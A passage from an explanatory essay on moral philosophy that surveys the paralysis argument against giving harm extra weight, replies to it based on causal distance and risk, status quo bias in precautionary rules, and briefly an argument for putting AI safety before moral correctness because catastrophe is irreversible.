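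The third prevents a similar bonus for benefits from cancelling the penalty for harms. If you have a single dose of a drug and can either save one person with it or let someone else use it to save five, you should let them save the five. So it can't matter much that you would be saving the one person yourself.

The fourth assumption relies on Lenman's point that even trivial acts can change who will exist. A trip to buy milk slightly delays other drivers, so different children are born, who will grow up to drive. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures showing that the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that three in 1,000 accidents are fatal. About one in 100 of these new drivers will therefore be in a fatal accident. The new drivers will also change who exists in the next generation. But the trip also prevents the accidents of the drivers who would otherwise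 have existed.

Suppose the trip eventually causes 100 deaths and prevents 100. Compared with staying at home, its harm delta is zero apart from the value of the milk. But if each death caused counts for 1 + λ and each death prevented counts for 1, the trip has a penalty of 100λ. Even if λ is only 0.01, the penalty equals one death, which far outweighs the value of the milk. The penalty can also outweigh the benefit of saving a child if the rescue has larger indirect effects. Harm-penalised utility gives the same result when doing nothing is the baseline, because it also gives extra weight to gross harm.

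MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday life to rolling a pair of magic dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and you get a dollar for rolling. Most people who think harm matters more than benefit would refuse to roll. MacAskill and Mogensen intend the argument as a *reductio* whose conclusion nobody should accept, so people who hold the first two assumptions have to explain where it goes wrong.

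### Whether we do the distant harm

One reply is that we shouldn't count effects we can't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that no fixed probability can separate the effects we should count from those we can ignore. If we could ignore a certain small chance of killing one person, we could also ignore the same chance of killing a million. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, adds that we can foresee that some harm will occur without knowing who will suffer it. Someone who pours a chemical into a well, knowing that it will eventually become poisonous, can't excuse themselves by saying they don't know when.

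The reply that other people's choices come between our actions and the harm also seems to fail, because most people think it wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even though the dictator gives the orders. The length and complexity of the causal chain don't seem to matter either. If someone presses a button that starts a machine with millions of unknown parts, and a spectator dies as a result, the person who pressed it has killed the spectator.

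A more technical reply appeals to the non-identity problem. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action can harm only people who would also have existed without it, and eventually no such people will be left. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that this would take hundreds or thousands of years. Until then, the people who exist because of the trip will harm many others who would have existed anyway.

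The sixth assumption is less secure, because keeping still can do harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until they suffocate, you have done more than allow them to die. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a test that gives this result: roughly, you make something happen if most of the other ways you could have moved would have prevented it, and you allow it if most of them wouldn't have. Almost any movement would have saved the person underneath you, while most movements wouldn't save a drowning stranger.

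But Bennett's test also implies that Henry kills Bill if Henry lies daydreaming while dust settles on an electric circuit and sets off a bomb. Any movement would have disturbed the dust, yet Henry seems only to have let Bill die. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they don't know exactly what makes the earthquake case different. They think that if morality doesn't require us to keep still, it will require something almost as bad, such as never making a plan.

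The agent that leaves the front door open, so that the wind breaks a vase, is also hard to classify, in this case because it opened the door itself. *Letting Climate Change* calls such cases "letting oneself do harm" and compares them to climate change. It treats them as unusual cases of allowing harm, but argues that the harm's origin in one's own action also matters.

### Whether anyone's risk increases

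Unruh accepts that a trip to the shops does distant harm, but denies that this is a strong reason to stay at home. She first considers whether the right to take small risks in daily life could justify the trip, but it can't, because the trip is almost certain to cause a death. Her successful reply depends on whose risk the trip increases.

Suppose a rock on the edge of a motorway bridge is likely to fall soon, and Ann replaces it with an identical rock. If the new rock falls and kills a driver, Ann has caused the death, but she hasn't increased any driver's risk, and the old rock would probably have killed someone else. Unruh thinks replacing the rock is much easier to justify than putting one on a bridge that had none. The trip to the shops is like replacing the rock, because for any person in the distant future, the trip is as likely to prevent a fatal accident as to cause one.

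MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered such a reply and rejected it because of another case. A town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever stopping would lead to the deaths of more than one person on board. The ambulance improves everyone's chance of survival, yet buying it seems wrong for the same reason as driving over one person to save five.

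Unruh answers that we have to consider each kind of harm separately. The ambulance lowers everyone's total risk of death but increases their risk of being run over by an ambulance. A company that sells a product can't ignore the cancers it causes just because it prevents as many cancers of another type. The trip to the shops, by contrast, doesn't increase anyone's risk of any particular harm.

This seems to be the best reply. It uses a measure between the harm delta and gross harm, which averages over chance events but doesn't let a benefit to one person cancel a harm to another, or a benefit of one kind cancel a harm of another kind. That is enough to condemn the ambulance without condemning the trip. But it is hard to decide what counts as a kind of harm. If death in an accident caused by someone who exists because of your trip were its own kind, the trip would increase everyone's risk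 of it. Unruh's reply therefore works only if harms are classified by what happens to the victim, not by what led to it.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different response to the paralysis argument. The forum post *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* notes that even people who give harm extra weight may accept killing one person to save billions, because the benefit is much larger. An action could therefore be permissible despite its indirect harms if it made the whole future much better. MacAskill and Mogensen cite an estimate by Bostrom that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. But this response would permit only actions that serve the distant future, so we would have to devote our whole lives to it. Anyone who accepts Unruh's reply can avoid that demand.

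### Precaution and the status quo

Precautionary rules give special weight to serious harm when the evidence is uncertain. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a moderate version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these stronger versions would forbid every option, including regulation and doing nothing, because every option carries some risk.

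Critics also accuse such rules of status quo bias, a preference for the present state of things merely because it is the present state. Harm-penalised utility can produce this bias. Suppose that, out of every 100 patients, a treatment saves 15 and kills 10 who would otherwise have lived, and that λ is 1. A hospital that doesn't use the treatment will refuse to start, because the rule counts the 10 deaths twice and they then outweigh the 15 lives saved. A hospital that already uses it, and takes current practice as its baseline, will refuse to stop, because stopping would save 10 patients but lead to the deaths of 15 others. Both hospitals therefore continue their current practice, although the second saves five more patients in every 100.

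An agent with this rule stays with the baseline whenever the ratio of benefit to harm is between 1/(1 + λ) and 1 + λ. If λ is 100, as in the aripiprazole example, the agent would make a change only if it did more than 101 times as much good as harm.

Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this bias in 2006. If people object both to increasing something and to decreasing it, they should explain why its present level is best. The first hospital could answer that starting the treatment would kill patients, whereas not starting it would only let patients die. The second can't easily say the same, since patients who die after it stops the treatment die of their disease. If both hospitals used no treatment as the baseline, they would agree that neither should treat, but the second hospital would lose five patients in every 100.

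Irreversibility is a better defence of precaution because it doesn't depend on which course is already in place. D'Alessandro uses it to argue that safety should come before moral correctness when an AI system might cause a catastrophe. We can usually undo a safety measure, but not human extinction. We also can't be sure that a system's moral judgment is right. The designers would have to choose the right principles and train the system to follow them, and the system would have to apply them correctly and approximate them well when it couldn't apply them directly. If each of these four steps had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 66%.

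This argument works without giving harm extra weight, because the expected difference in harm between acting and delaying already includes the value of learning before an irreversible choice. But D'Alessandro's advice to put safety first until we have removed as much uncertainty as possible needs a stopping point. Once more research is unlikely to change the decision, irreversibility alone no longer justifies what is lost by waiting.
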